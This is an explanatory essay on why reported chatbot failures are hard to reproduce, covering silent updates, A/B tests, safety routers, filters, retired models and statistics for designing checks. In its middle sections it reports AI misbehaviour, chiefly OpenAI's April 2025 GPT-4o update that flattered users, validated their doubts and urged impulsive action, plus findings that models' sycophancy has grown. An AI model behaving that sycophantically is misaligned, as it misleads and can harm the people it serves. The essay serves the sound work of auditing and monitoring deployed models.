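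When a model has been retired, the cause of a failed replication is at least clear, because requests to the model return nothing. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it names could no longer be queried on 17 August 2026. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) used a 2024 version of Claude and had to complete those experiments before Anthropic withdrew it. According to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), some medical papers came out after the model they tested had already been retired, so nobody has ever had the chance to replicate their results on the same system.

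### How many accounts a check needs

Repeating a prompt from one account addresses random variation but not A/B tests, because the account stays in the same arm (*sticky assignment*). A tester needs more accounts to have a good chance of reaching a small arm.

If a fault exists only in an arm that holds a share *p* of accounts, the chance that *n* independent accounts include at least one from that arm is

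$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For an arm with 5% of accounts, 59 accounts give a 95% chance of including one. For an arm with 1%, the tester needs 299. (Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300.)

A tester who includes an affected account can still miss the fault, because it may not appear in every conversation. Suppose it appears in 30% of conversations on affected accounts, and 5% of accounts are affected. With one conversation per account, the tester needs 199 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. With ten conversations per account, 61 accounts are enough, but the total rises from 199 conversations to 610. A tester who pays for conversations therefore does better to spread them over as many accounts as possible, but repeated conversations on each account help when accounts are scarce.

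The formula assumes that the accounts are a random sample, but 59 new accounts opened in one office are not. A provider might exclude all 59 by running a test only on paying users, only in America or only on people who joined before a certain date. Volunteers using their own accounts are a better sample. The 200 people whom Hannak and colleagues paid to search Google would have had an 87% chance of including someone from a test arm with 1% of users, and would almost certainly have included someone from an arm with 5%.

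If a tester tries each of 59 suitable accounts often enough and none shows the fault, the tester can reasonably say that an arm with at least 5% of accounts probably doesn't have it today. A smaller arm may still have it, and trying more accounts won't reveal a fault that appeared only in a test that ended last week.

### Designing a check

Suppose a newspaper wants to check the fasting report properly. It might recruit 60 volunteers, both free and paying users, and ask each to send the exact prompt five times in new conversations on each of three dates, for a total of 900 answers. The group has a 95% chance of including someone from a 5% arm. If the fault appears in 30% of conversations on an affected account, it will almost certainly appear at least once in that volunteer's 15 tries.

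Each volunteer should send a few control prompts on other subjects, such as a training plan for a ten-kilometre run, at the same time as the fasting prompt. If one account gives reckless fasting plans and its running plans also differ from everyone else's, that account may be on another version. If every account's answers to the controls change between the first date and the second, the provider has probably made a general change. Rewording the fasting prompt also helps, because the GDELT Project found that changing a few words often brought back a bias that a company had just fixed. If the original wording now gets a safe answer but a close paraphrase still gets a dangerous plan, a narrow fix is a more likely explanation than a false report.

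Detecting a change requires tests on several dates. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes a project that tests one of Anthropic's models every day with the same questions and a fixed version of the software that sends them. The developer first tried 2,336 questions four times each. About 97% were no use for detecting small changes, because the model always got them right or always got them wrong. That left a panel of 78 questions and a separate control set of 12. Accuracy on the panel was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that, which is no detectable change. The uncertainty on each comparison was about 1.8 percentage points, so a real fall of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Mathematics and science questions would also be a poor test of a filter for health advice. But the same method of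 choosing questions could be used there, because a prompt that sometimes gets a bad answer reveals small changes better than one that never does.

The newspaper should recruit in more than one country and treat each country as a separate search. If an arm holds 5% of one country's accounts, recruiting twenty volunteers in each of three countries gives only a 64% chance of including someone from that arm. Raising the chance to 95% would take 59 volunteers in each country.

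The last comparison is with an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a downloaded copy is a known, fixed version, although they advise recording where and when it was downloaded and the hardware and software used to run it. The newspaper would send the same prompts to this copy on every date. The copy stays the same, so if the share of its answers marked as dangerous rises between dates by more than chance would explain, the marking has changed. This can easily happen when the tester uses a commercial chatbot to mark the answers, because that chatbot may also receive a silent update.

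A large test also produces false alarms. If the newspaper compares each of 60 accounts with the rest and uses the standard 5% threshold, it should expect about three accounts to look unusual by chance. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* recommends confidence intervals and a correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler safeguard is to test the unusual accounts again on the same day and check whether they still look unusual.

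### What to write down

Anyone who reports a fault can make it easier to check by giving the product, whether they used the app or the API, the model name on the screen, the type of account, the country, the memory and other settings, the time and time zone, and the complete conversation. It also helps to say how many times they tried and how often the fault appeared. If a checker knows that it appeared three times in ten tries, they can work out how many attempts to make, which they can't do from a single screenshot.

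Angermeir and colleagues, some of whom had helped write guidelines of this kind for software engineering, checked the 85 papers against several of their items: the exact model version, the sampling settings, the prompts and the handling of long inputs. Fifty papers reported their prompts and 29 reported the temperature. Eight identified the model only as "LLM" or "ChatGPT".

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications and other records, recommends that authors identify the system they tested, date the claim, note any changes when a journal accepts the paper, and publish later updates as new versions beside the old text. One record in the audit was published three days after it was accepted, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends publishing the origin of every number in a results table.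 Its authors audited seven claims and assumptions behind a table of their own and found only one still strongly supported. They found the problems without new data, so a changed model was not the cause.

Even good records do not tie a claim to the exact system that produced the failure. A user can write down the model name and the time, but not the A/B arm or the filter version, because the app doesn't show them. Michaelov and colleagues observe that a version and a date mainly help later readers recognise when they should not assume the same behaviour. Providers' own claims are often hard to check as well. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 AI developers and could verify only 21% of them directly from the information released with them.

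### How long findings last

Even a well-documented finding may not describe the models that people use a year later. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in the effect by model release date, then divided the trend's value for September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A result of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means that it has disappeared.

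A finding counted as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

One of the expired findings dates from 2023, when two researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Recent models rarely invent references when given the same prompts. Most of the other expired findings concern things that models used to do badly, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. Models had become less susceptible, though still not immune, to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The findings that lasted mostly concern preferences and judgement. For example, models' tendency to praise whatever the user seems to prefer had become stronger.

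The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), puts the average lifetime of expired findings at about 16 months, but lifetimes vary widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the behavior, while models' stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

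Queen and Zou tested later systems, so their results don't refute the findings that expired. But the results do show how often an honest attempt to confirm an old report should be expected to fail. If a checker uses today's models to test a report that is a year or two old, 44% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that the fault has gone. Using that figure in the earlier calculation, a failed replication lowers confidence in the report from 0.70 to about 0.54.

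It is only a first guess, because widely cited faults are probably the ones developers work hardest to remove. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time on models that respond to observed problems. An obscure fault may last longer. The verdicts also describe a trend across many models, so an expired effect can still be strong in some of them.

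Much of the trouble comes from how authors phrase their claims. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of a paper published in April 2026 which concluded that doctoral students outperform "generative AI" on certain kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Turner does not dispute the design or the results. But a better model could make the paper's broad conclusion false, while the narrower claim that doctoral students outperformed GPT-4o would remain true. Turner proposes publishing before peer review, which would get results out sooner but would not narrow a claim that is too broad.

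### The value of a finding about one configuration

A finding may seem unimportant if it holds only for one configuration and that configuration no longer exists. Nobody can use the system or check the finding any more, and the provider may have fixed the fault. Researchers might do better to study the chatbot that people use now.

The objection is right about some uses of such a finding. The finding can't show whether the chatbot is safe for a parent's child tonight, or support a ranking of one company's models against another's. Michaelov and colleagues similarly argue that closed commercial models can't support general evaluations unless someone solves the versioning problem, but that they are good enough for an *existence proof*, which shows that something can happen.

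Proof that a failure happened even once can be very useful for safety. If a chatbot gave a dangerous fasting plan to someone with an eating disorder, a configuration that could do so got through the provider's checks and reached the public. That remains true after the configuration is gone, and the company will use the same or similar checks on its next update. Old faults also come back. The GDELT Project reports that regular model updates tend to undo earlier fixes for bias. With a record of the original fault, testers know what to look for in each new version.

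A configuration that no longer exists may also have had many users. Even a short test on 1% of ChatGPT's users reaches millions of people. If the test harmed some of them, they still deserve an explanation.

The objection is right that such a finding has to rest on the original evidence. While a fault is still in service, a careless report does little damage, because others can test it themselves. Once the configuration is gone, the only evidence is what the reporter saved and what the provider kept in its logs. A complete conversation with a time and an account type might let the provider find the exchange and identify the configuration that produced it, but a cropped screenshot probably would not, even if the report was true.

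## How often do chatbots change without notice?

The more likely a chatbot is to have changed since a report was made, the less a failed replication counts against that report, so checkers need a rough idea of how often chatbots change. The public evidence comes from a dispute over two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's account of an update it withdrew, and a few studies in which researchers asked chatbots the same questions day after day.

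### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched that March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied weakening it. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 through the API by asking each whether 500 numbers were prime. The March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

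But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March snapshot called almost all of these prime too, while the June snapshot called almost every number in both sets composite. On this evidence, neither snapshot could recognise a prime, and only the default answer had changed.

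Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do if someone finds the right prompt, from its *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Most capabilities come from the first and most expensive stage of training, which takes months and is not repeated for a given model. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability. Behaviour should therefore change much more often than capability. The same distinction applies to another of the 2023 results, a steep fall in the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written. The June snapshot had started adding explanatory text around the code, and the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

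Chen and colleagues later revised their test to include 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000. The March snapshot scored 84.0% and the June snapshot 51.1%. The March result looks much better than the one Narayanan and Kapoor found, probably because the new composites were easier. About four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which it could have done by identifying only those with small factors.

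The revised paper also identifies a plausible cause. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March snapshot did, writing 638 characters on average, and scored 24 points higher than it did without the instruction. The June snapshot did not follow the instruction and wrote about four characters, just enough for "[No]". Even if the model still had the capability, it had lost a useful behaviour, and software that relied on that prompt would have broken.

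Someone who repeats a reported prompt tests only how the model behaves, so a harmless answer does not show that the model has lost the ability to give the harmful one.

We can learn little about silent updates from the dispute over whether GPT-4 was getting worse, because both snapshots had dated names and anyone could still call either one. However, users had no description of how the snapshots differed. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

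### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a later change, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in much more detail. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch in May 2024. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new uses of memory and user feedback. In one part of training, software scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those scores.

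Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

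OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the new version was too flattering. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A regular user would have had the old version on the Wednesday before the rollout, the new version on Saturday, the new version with a different system prompt early on Monday, and the old version again the following Wednesday, all under the name GPT-4o.

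OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 is a borderline case of a silent update. Its entry in the *Model Release Notes* names the model and describes better timing in saving memories, improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". A reader would not have guessed from this that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI conceded that the notes lacked enough information, and said it had not announced the update more actively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

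In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback but did not mention the A/B test or the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), who had criticised that post as thin, welcomed the fuller account that followed and compared it to a good report on a service outage. There, OpenAI promised to tell users about future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each.

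### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Before the promise, OpenAI's notes on updates were sometimes almost empty. In August 2024, for example, it announced an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. Since the promise, it has announced many small changes but rarely explained their limitations. Ten days after the promise, it announced a minor change to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images, and in January 2026 it announced a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

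OpenAI first mentioned at least two changes in its model release notes only when it fully or partly reversed them. On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier, but the notes have no entry for the deployment.

The other case lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at the Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful reasoning. OpenAI first mentioned these changes in the notes on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting. For those 25 days, anyone who compared answers at that setting with answers from December would have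 been testing two different configurations without knowing it.

OpenAI has done worse at keeping its promise to explain limitations. Its model release notes from June 2025 to August 2026 contain about ten entries on changes to an existing model or its settings. Only one, on ChatGPT's voice mode, lists known limitations. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro on 16 October 2026, it listed faster responses, better use of tools and several agents working in parallel, but no drawbacks.

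This check may have missed announcements of the o4-mini snapshot or the shorter thinking times that OpenAI made elsewhere. More importantly, it cannot detect changes that OpenAI never disclosed. Both lapses are known because OpenAI later disclosed them, and finding undisclosed changes requires measurements from outside the company.

### Five chatbots over thirty days

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports such measurements, made through ordinary chat apps. The study was meant to find out how far people can rely on chatbots' judgments of public policy, but its design also suits a search for unannounced changes.

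From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev questioned five chatbot configurations: Mistral's Vibe in its Think mode, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max. One prompt asked the chatbot to judge 40 actions by the last four American administrations, such as the Affordable Care Act and the 2018 tariffs on China. Each judgment had to include a score from −5 to +5 for the action's effect on Americans over 50 years, a confidence from 1 to 5, and a comment of up to 100 characters. The other prompt asked the chatbot to score 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

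Vasilyev ran both prompts twice a day on each configuration, always in a new temporary chat so that earlier conversations could not affect the answer. That made 600 runs and 16,500 judgments.

The second run of each day came immediately after the first and used the identical prompt, so the difference between them measures chance. If $s_{t,1}$ and $s_{t,2}$ are a chatbot's two scores for the same action on day *t*, then

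$$\text{same-day noise} = \text{average of } |s_{t,1} - s_{t,2}|$$

$$\text{drift over } d \text{ days} = \text{average of } |s_{t+d,i} - s_{t,j}|$$

where *i* and *j* are each run 1 or run 2, and the averages cover all days and actions. Drift that is no larger than the noise would give no reason to think that anything had changed.

| Two scores for the same action | Average difference in points |
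|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

Scores differed more between days than within a day, but changes in the chatbots may not explain most of that gap. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day and used the same order for both runs that day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, most likely because of the new order. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. A user who waited a month would therefore usually have seen a smaller difference than one who switched to another company's chatbot.

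A monthly average can hide a change that lasts a week. Vasilyev found three such changes by looking at the results day by day.

### Sonnet's changing cutoff date

Every day Vasilyev also asked the Claude models for their *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days (18 to 21 September and 23 and 24 September) it gave the end of August 2026. The different date would prove little by itself, because models are often wrong about themselves, but on those days Sonnet's comments were also 16% longer (82.5 characters against 71.0), and it rated the reforms as less contested and smaller in their effects. It also gave a score of zero to 4.6% of the actions, compared with 2.1% on other days.

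Vasilyev checked these differences with a *permutation test*. The method is to relabel the days at random and count how often the relabelled groups differ by as much as the real ones. After leaving out 28 September, when Sonnet gave both cutoff dates at different times, Vasilyev had 29 days, six of them unusual. A computer can try every possible choice of six days:

$$\binom{29}{6} = 475{,}020$$

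Fewer than one choice in 10,000 produced as large a difference in comment length, and the same was true of the contestedness ratings. About one in 50 produced as large a difference in the share of zero scores.

These figures probably overstate the certainty. The test treats the days as independent, but the six unusual days fell within a single week, and any other influence that lasted several days would also have produced a cluster. A stricter test would keep the pattern of the six days intact and only slide it along the calendar. The pattern has only 29 possible positions in 29 days, so the lowest p-value that test could give is 1/29, or about 3%.

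The best evidence comes from 22 September, in the middle of the unusual week, when Sonnet went back to giving January as its cutoff and its comment length and contestedness ratings returned to normal. All three changed again the next day. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. It was not the next version, Sonnet 5.5, which appeared in the app on 28 September and gave a cutoff of June.

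### Mistral's migration

On 27 September the Mistral app renamed its incognito mode "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was moving Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. The migration had begun on 14 September and, according to the company's release notes, proceeded in phases. The old Think mode ran on Mistral's Magistral models, but Mistral's documentation does not name the model behind the new one.

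This was the largest of the three changes. Comments on the presidential actions grew from 31 characters to 90, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92. The size of the scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Mistral's two daily runs also agreed more closely, and its scores for the actions moved towards those of the other chatbots. For five of the eight quantities that Vasilyev compared, including confidence and comment length, the ranges of daily values before and after the switch did not overlap, so the difference is clear without a statistical test.

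Mistral announced the migration, but users could not learn from the announcement when their own accounts would move or how the answers would change. Two people comparing answers on 20 September could have been using different systems, and the main clue in the app would have been the name of a menu option.

### Opus's five unusual days

On 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores at both effort settings. At the Max setting, it gave 14.3% of the actions a score of zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September and 0.2% afterwards. Its confidence fell by about half a point, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared in about twice as many comments. The comments were no longer than usual, and the cutoff date that Opus gave did not change. The episode was over by 22September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev continued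 to question Opus 5 after the release. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause is unknown.

Vasilyev had found the five unusual days by looking at the data, and a test on days picked that way will nearly always show a difference. The permutation test therefore compared all nine days before the release with all 21 days from the release on, which diluted the five unusual days with four normal ones. Even so, 11 of 12 quantities differed at the usual 5% threshold. The 12 are not independent, since they are six measurements on each of two settings that moved together, and the data may have influenced the choice of the release date as the dividing point. The change still looks real, but the evidence is weaker than for Mistral.

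Both Sonnet and Opus behaved unusually on 18, 19 and 21 September. That could be a coincidence, or Anthropic may have been changing something the two models shared as it prepared to release new models. The effects differed enough that a single cause is far from certain.

### A change for everyone or an experiment?

Vasilyev appears to have used one account for each service, which is not enough to tell how many other people had the same change. Anthropic might have altered Sonnet for everybody, or only for a test group that included Vasilyev's account. Mistral's case is clear only because the company described its migration.

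Sonnet returned to normal for one day and then changed again, and on 28 September it gave both cutoff dates. An ordinary A/B test would not explain this, because an account typically stays in the same arm. A router that chooses a version for each conversation would fit better, as would a change that Anthropic made, withdrew and made again. Asking the same questions from a second account at the same time would have helped to separate these possibilities.

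Relying on a single account is less of a problem for measuring how often one user's chatbot changes, since a change limited to a test group still affects the users in that group. But the person checking a report usually has a different account from the person who made it, and one account's history does not show how often two accounts differ on the same day.

Other limits narrowed what the study could find. Vasilyev worded each prompt only one way, in English, and asked only about American policy. Three of the five configurations were Anthropic's, and none was ChatGPT. Vasilyev also acknowledges that the study may have missed smaller changes.

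### Daily questions during an election

An earlier and much larger study used APIs instead of chat apps. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They had wanted to include chat apps, but the apps limited how many questions one account could ask, and past chats could affect later answers. Avoiding that would have meant opening new accounts every day. Even without the apps, the project cost $33,482 on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

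The researchers compared thousands of free-text answers using software that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an *embedding*. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers measured how far each day's answer lay from the average answer to the same question. On a graph of these distances, a lasting change appears as a step.

The researchers found abrupt shifts in the models' answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and could explain only the last. They had been calling GPT-4o by its alias, which OpenAI pointed at a newer snapshot on 2 October. Only GPT-4o's answers shifted that day, as expected. The unexplained shifts were small. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by gender with "It's not possible to accurately predict". Afterwards it typically began with an apology.

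The step on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models. It would be odd for two competing companies to change several models on the same day, and at least two of the Claude models were dated snapshots. A change in the researchers' own software seems at least as likely. Cen and colleagues report in a footnote that the version of Perplexity's model in their study also changed that day, which suggests that they were adjusting their setup around then. Gemini showed no step, which counts against this explanation, but its answers varied so much from day to day that a small step would have been hard to see.

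In another case, the researchers traced an apparent change to their own method. In mid-October, the answers of a version of GPT-4o with web search seemed to shift. More of them were incomplete, probably because the researchers had set a limit of 128 tokens to save money. Outside monitors have to record their own changes as well as the provider's, so that they don't attribute the effects of their own changes to the provider.

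The answers also varied irregularly from day to day, although Cen and colleagues had set the temperature to zero and these models had no internet access. The researchers could not identify the cause. A likely cause is the effect of batch size on a model's arithmetic.

### Ten releases behind one name

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model through its API under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. The changes behind that name are publicly documented, unlike the unexplained steps of 2024. In the company's release notes, Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases in nineteen months under the same name.

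Anyone could look up these updates, so they were not silent. But if a research paper names its model only as "deepseek-chat", the model could be any of the ten versions. If new versions had come out regularly, about every two months, a test repeated a month later would have used a different version about half the time.

### Why there is no reliable rate

Vasilyev's study followed four chatbots for 30 days, counting the two Opus settings as one chatbot, and found three changes in 120 chatbot-days, or one change per chatbot every 40 days. This rate is not trustworthy because it is based on only three events, and its 95% interval runs from one change every 14 days to one every 194. At the estimated rate, a given chatbot would have about a 16% chance of changing within a week of a report, but the data are compatible with anything from 4% to 40%.

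The real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic released two new Claude models during that month, and providers may adjust older models more often around a release. Mistral announced its change, so only two of the three could count as silent updates. Unusual results are also more likely to attract attention than a month without a detectable change, such as the one NinjaHawk recorded for Opus 5.5.

Bugs can also change a chatbot's behaviour without an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while the API stayed the same. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. For someone checking a reported failure, such a bug has the same effect as an update, but a count of updates would leave it out.

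Chishti and colleagues also saw a possible change themselves. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their tests one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspected a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance is an equally good explanation.

A count of all changes would also not show how often health advice changes. Opus 5 gave more cautious scores for five days in September, but nobody knows whether it would have given different advice about a ten-day fast.

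Abraham and Bucknall note that even reliably estimating how many changes go undocumented would require continuously monitoring providers' APIs, changelogs and archives over long periods. Monitoring chat apps would also require many accounts, in several countries and on several plans.

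## Do region, language and topic decide which system answers?

Two people can reach different systems on the same evening even if the provider has changed nothing for weeks. Suppose a woman in Berlin asks a chatbot in German for a ten-day fasting plan and gets one without a warning. A checker in Boston tries an English translation of her prompt and gets advice to see a doctor. The language and location are different, and the type of account probably is too. Any of these differences might have sent the checker to a different system, or the same system might behave differently in English.

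### Three causes that look alike

One possible cause is that the model learned to be more careful in English than in German. Another is that a filter recognises dangerous English requests but misses many German ones. A third is that a router sends German requests to a different model.

A short formula shows why these are hard to tell apart. Let *f(l)* be the share of requests in language *l* that a filter blocks, *r<sub>m</sub>(l)* the share that a router sends to model *m*, and *h<sub>m</sub>(l)* the share of that model's answers that are dangerous. If the filter blocks requests regardless of how the model would have answered, then

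$$P(\text{dangerous answer} \mid l) = \bigl(1 - f(l)\bigr)\sum_m r_m(l)\,h_m(l)$$

Someone who counts only dangerous answers can't tell whether a difference between languages comes from the model, a filter or a router. Suppose testers get a dangerous plan in 6% of English tries and 18% of German ones. A single unfiltered model could have those two rates. The same result could come from a model with a 20% rate in both languages, behind a filter that blocks 70% of English requests and 10% of German ones. It could also come from two models, one that gives a dangerous plan 24% of the time and one that never does, if a router sends the first model a quarter of the English requests and three-quarters of the German ones.

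Filters are often the easiest to identify, because they can leave traces. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between browser and server (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). In some cases the model wrote part or all of an answer before an error message replaced it on the screen, and nearly complete answers had already reached the user's computer. A model that refused on its own would not have produced that text. Filters on the user's question gave very consistent results across repeated tries, but filters on the model's answer did not, so a block that appears only on some tries can still come from a filter.

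To find out what the model does by itself, researchers can run a downloaded copy without the provider's filters or router. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, compared DeepSeek V3 on their own servers with the same model through DeepSeek's API. On statements about religion in China, the API refused, evaded or hedged 41.4% of the time and the downloaded copy about 24%. Much of the caution therefore seems to be in the weights, and the rest probably comes from the company's service or from different settings. Across all topics the gap was much smaller: 26.8% of the API's answers were evasive or hedged, against 23.2% of the copy's. (The paper's abstract gives this difference the wrong way round.)

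The best evidence of a router is a record of which model answered, but outsiders seldom have one. None of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses the route in its API responses. *IBIB* (2026), a proposal for testing business AI systems, points out that a benchmark that never checks the route cannot distinguish a model's failure from a refusal by the route. It found no documented case of a published benchmark making this mistake, but leaderboards don't keep the records that would reveal one.

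*The name is not the model* describes a June 2026 test in which the same harmful requests went to one Gemini model name by two routes. One route returned far more harmful answers than the other. Switching off Google's documented safety filter on the stricter route made little difference, so that filter did not explain the gap. The test did not establish whether the routes differed in their weights, in hidden instructions or in something else.

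### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI has confirmed that it routed some ChatGPT messages by topic. On 2 September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send conversations showing "acute distress" to models better suited to them. On 27 September, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending much milder messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a "safety routing system". In his statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), he said it was triggered by "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. The router chose a model for each message, so one emotional sentence could switch the model for a single reply. Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

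*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), by a user called Lex, covers 48 exchanges. The logs include a field naming the model that answered. When Lex wrote "Distil that last reply for me", the selected model, GPT-5, did so. When Lex used a pet name for the chatbot, writing "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", gpt-5-chat-safety replied.

The logged names are good evidence that the switch happened, especially alongside Turley's confirmation, but weaker evidence of what triggered it. Lex was one user with one style of conversation, and a single pair of messages can't show whether the praise, the pet name or the earlier conversation caused the switch. Lex also concluded that the router was meant to police users' attachment to the chatbot, which logs of model names cannot establish. According to The Decoder, users identified what seemed to be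 another destination, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might involve something illegal.

The router also overrode users' choice of model. When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users complained that they had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 but received answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". The Decoder reports that users said the triggers included complaints about work and fictional violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game.

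A test of GPT-4o in ChatGPT could therefore have been partly a test of another model. Suppose GPT-4o gives a harmful reply to 30% of a set of emotional messages and the safety model to 5%. If the router diverts 80% of the messages at random, the tester will measure

$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

The 10% figure is the right answer for someone who wants to know how safe ChatGPT is, because the router is part of the deployed system. But it describes neither model on its own, so attributing it to GPT-4o is a mistake. A developer who sent the same messages directly to GPT-4o would get 30%, and each tester might accuse the other of an error.

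The router was meant to divert sensitive messages, on which the selected model may be most likely to fail, so the messages that GPT-4o did answer would tend to be easy ones. Discarding the diverted replies and scoring the rest would therefore make GPT-4o look safer than it is.

Message-by-message routing also makes a conversation harder to repeat. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT for an hour as if to a friend may get the safety model for a question about fasting, while someone who checks the result by pasting only the question, neutrally worded, gets the default model. Asking ChatGPT which model is active may not identify the one that wrote the previous reply, because the router handles that question as a new message. The question might also cause a switch, since Lex's examples include questions about the chatbot's own nature. Anyone testing such a system needs to record the model shown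 for every reply, where the app shows one.

About four months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI removed the model router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan, The Decoder reported, citing WIRED. This also ended the routing of their distressed messages to a safety model. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, and OpenAI justified the change by pointing to that model's better results on safety benchmarks. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The same distressed message could then go to different models depending on the sender's plan, and a free user whose message was routed to the safety model in October could not get the same routing in January.

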